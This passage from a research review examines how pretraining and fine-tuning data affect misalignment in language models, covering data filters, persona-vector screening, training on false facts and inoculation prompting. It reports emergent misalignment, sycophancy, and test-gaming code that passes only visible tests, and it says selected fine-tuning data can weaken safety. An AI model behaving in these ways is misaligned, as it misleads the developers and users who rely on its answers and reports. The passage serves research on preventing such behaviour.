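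The filter's limited effect suggests that text about AI is not the only source of misaligned answers. Tice and colleagues designed the filter to catch all 230 documents in a hand-labeled set about AI or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, yet the model trained on the filtered data chose the misaligned action in 31 percent of the article questions. Some of those choices may reflect confusion, since random answers would be misaligned 50 percent of the time.

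Later training changed the documents' effects in ways that an additive model cannot describe. Documents about badly behaved AI, spread throughout pretraining, raised the rate of misaligned answers to the article questions from 45 to 51 percent. All the models then went through the same chat and safety training. Afterward, with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on these documents gave misaligned answers 21 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained without them.

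This reversal could be due to chance, because there was only one model per version. But if it is real, a developer who scored documents before chat training might delete some that would improve the final model. The reversal did not occur when the documents appeared only near the end of pretraining. Those models gave misaligned answers 42 to 43 percent of the time after chat training.

The documents about well-behaved AI had a more lasting benefit. After chat training, the model trained on them throughout pretraining gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time with the same prompt. Further training on about 730 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions did not undo the improvement. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations made all the models broadly misaligned.

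Timing also mattered. Before chat training, adding these documents in a short final stage lowered misaligned answers from 45 to 0.9 percent, a larger drop than from spreading about ten times as many throughout pretraining. Stories about good AI characters worked much less well than documents about the specific risks in the test. The models chose between two written options, so the results may not carry over to deception in real conversations.

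### Screening fine-tuning data with persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed using persona vectors to find harmful examples before a model is trained on them. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automatic process can find such a direction from a plain-language description of the trait.

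For a prompt *x* with training reply *y*, the screening score is

**v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y′*)],

where **v** is the persona vector, **a** gives the model's activations, and *y′* is the reply that the model would have written itself. A high score means that the training reply shows more of the trait than the model's own reply does.

*Concept Influence* derives this score from an influence function by ignoring differences in curvature between directions and assuming that a training example changes the model's activations in the same way on all other prompts. The score is therefore a rough estimate of an additive effect. Computing it for 1,000 examples takes 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions.

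In retraining tests, the screening scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions. They were less reliable for data such as incorrect mathematics, and a simpler version that omits the model's own reply sometimes failed completely. This fits the derivation, because an example is less likely to have the same effect on prompts very different from it.

The simpler version did best on real data. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a large public set of conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent of examples rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8, so the other 95 percent of the data was redundant by this measure. Training on less data may explain part of the lower evil score.

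*DataShield* (2026) applies a similar screen to apparently harmless instruction data, scoring examples with a direction linked to compliance. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples made them much more vulnerable to harmful requests, while fine-tuning on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left their safety intact. Scoring examples individually can therefore distinguish harmful from safe data at the extremes, but this comparison doesn't test whether the examples' effects add.

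Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on false answers that contained nothing harmful. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4 percent to more than 60 percent as the answers became more obviously wrong.

They then taught the model false versions of 12 recent news events, each in two ways. In one dataset, the answers only asserted the false event. In the other, they described a coherent world in which the event had happened. Models trained on the coherent version were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 events. Across the events, the most misaligned models were those that still represented the true version internally after learning to state the false one. For the plain assertions, this correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions.

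Screening did not reveal which dataset was worse. Two content filters flagged 76 to 99 percent of openly harmful advice, but at most 2.2 percent of the examples in any of these datasets. Persona vectors responded to the false statements, but gave both versions similar scores.

These results suggest that the fine-tuning examples interact with what the model learned earlier. Training a model to assert a false event seems to cause more misalignment when earlier documents have taught it the true one. A direct test would be to teach the same false event to a model that had never learned the truth, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues have not tried. Their other experiments suggest a possible way to screen fine-tuning data, because the model's disbelief in the answers before training predicted how misaligned it would become.

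### The same examples with a different instruction

Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from an example without changing the reply in it. During fine-tuning, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When each training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. Training with a general instruction to be a malicious assistant also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three kinds of data, including insecure code.

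Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training has less to change. If a model shows a trait with probability *q*, the loss on an example that shows it is −log *q*, and the slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds of the trait is −(1 − *q*). If *q* is 0.02 without the instruction, the example pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.98. If the instruction raises *q* to 0.95, the strength is only 0.05.

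The same factor makes later examples of a trait add less than earlier ones, even in log-odds.

In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found support for this explanation in four of the five cases they tested. Instructions that more strongly brought out a bad behavior before training were better at preventing the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one test, they trained a model only on code that cheated by passing the visible test and failing others. With two of their four instructions, the trained model wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

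The method can be sensitive to wording. In a test of sycophancy, changing "Behave" to "Respond" in the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it much less effective.

Adding an instruction to an example makes it a different training unit, just as giving flawed code an educational purpose does, so most of these results are compatible with additivity. One experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to testing an interaction between separate units. They first taught a model to write in capitals when told it was Alice and in Spanish when told it was Bob. Instructions that relied on these associations then worked as inoculation, but not on a model without the earlier training. The second set of examples was the same in both cases, so its effect depended on the first set.

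### Can a filter isolate a value?

Filtering by category is useful because the developer doesn't need to know how the documents combine. Removing the whole category works if their effects add, if they are redundant, or if the behavior needs any one of them. The developer can test this by training one model with the category and one without it. The biology experiment shows that category filtering can work even with a simple filter that removes too much.

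Filtering out a category of data prevents a behavior only if that category contains most of the data that supports it, which is less likely for a value than for a technical fact. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on a dataset of unusual tastes in art, music and literature, which a filter for harmful content would probably miss. Deception also appears in novels, news reports, card games and negotiations, so removing all of it would remove much of what a model needs to understand people.

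Removing bad examples can be counterproductive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training. They suggest that a model may need to see bad behavior to learn to avoid it, whereas it can't use a precise fact it never learned. Tice and colleagues explain their own results similarly, since many of the documents they added describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and then rejects it.

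For a developer trying to reduce deception, a filter is therefore worth testing if the deception appears to come from a narrow source. Otherwise, the results of Tice and colleagues suggest that adding examples of honesty under pressure is more promising. In either case, the developer needs to measure deception again after every later stage of training, which can weaken or reverse the effect.
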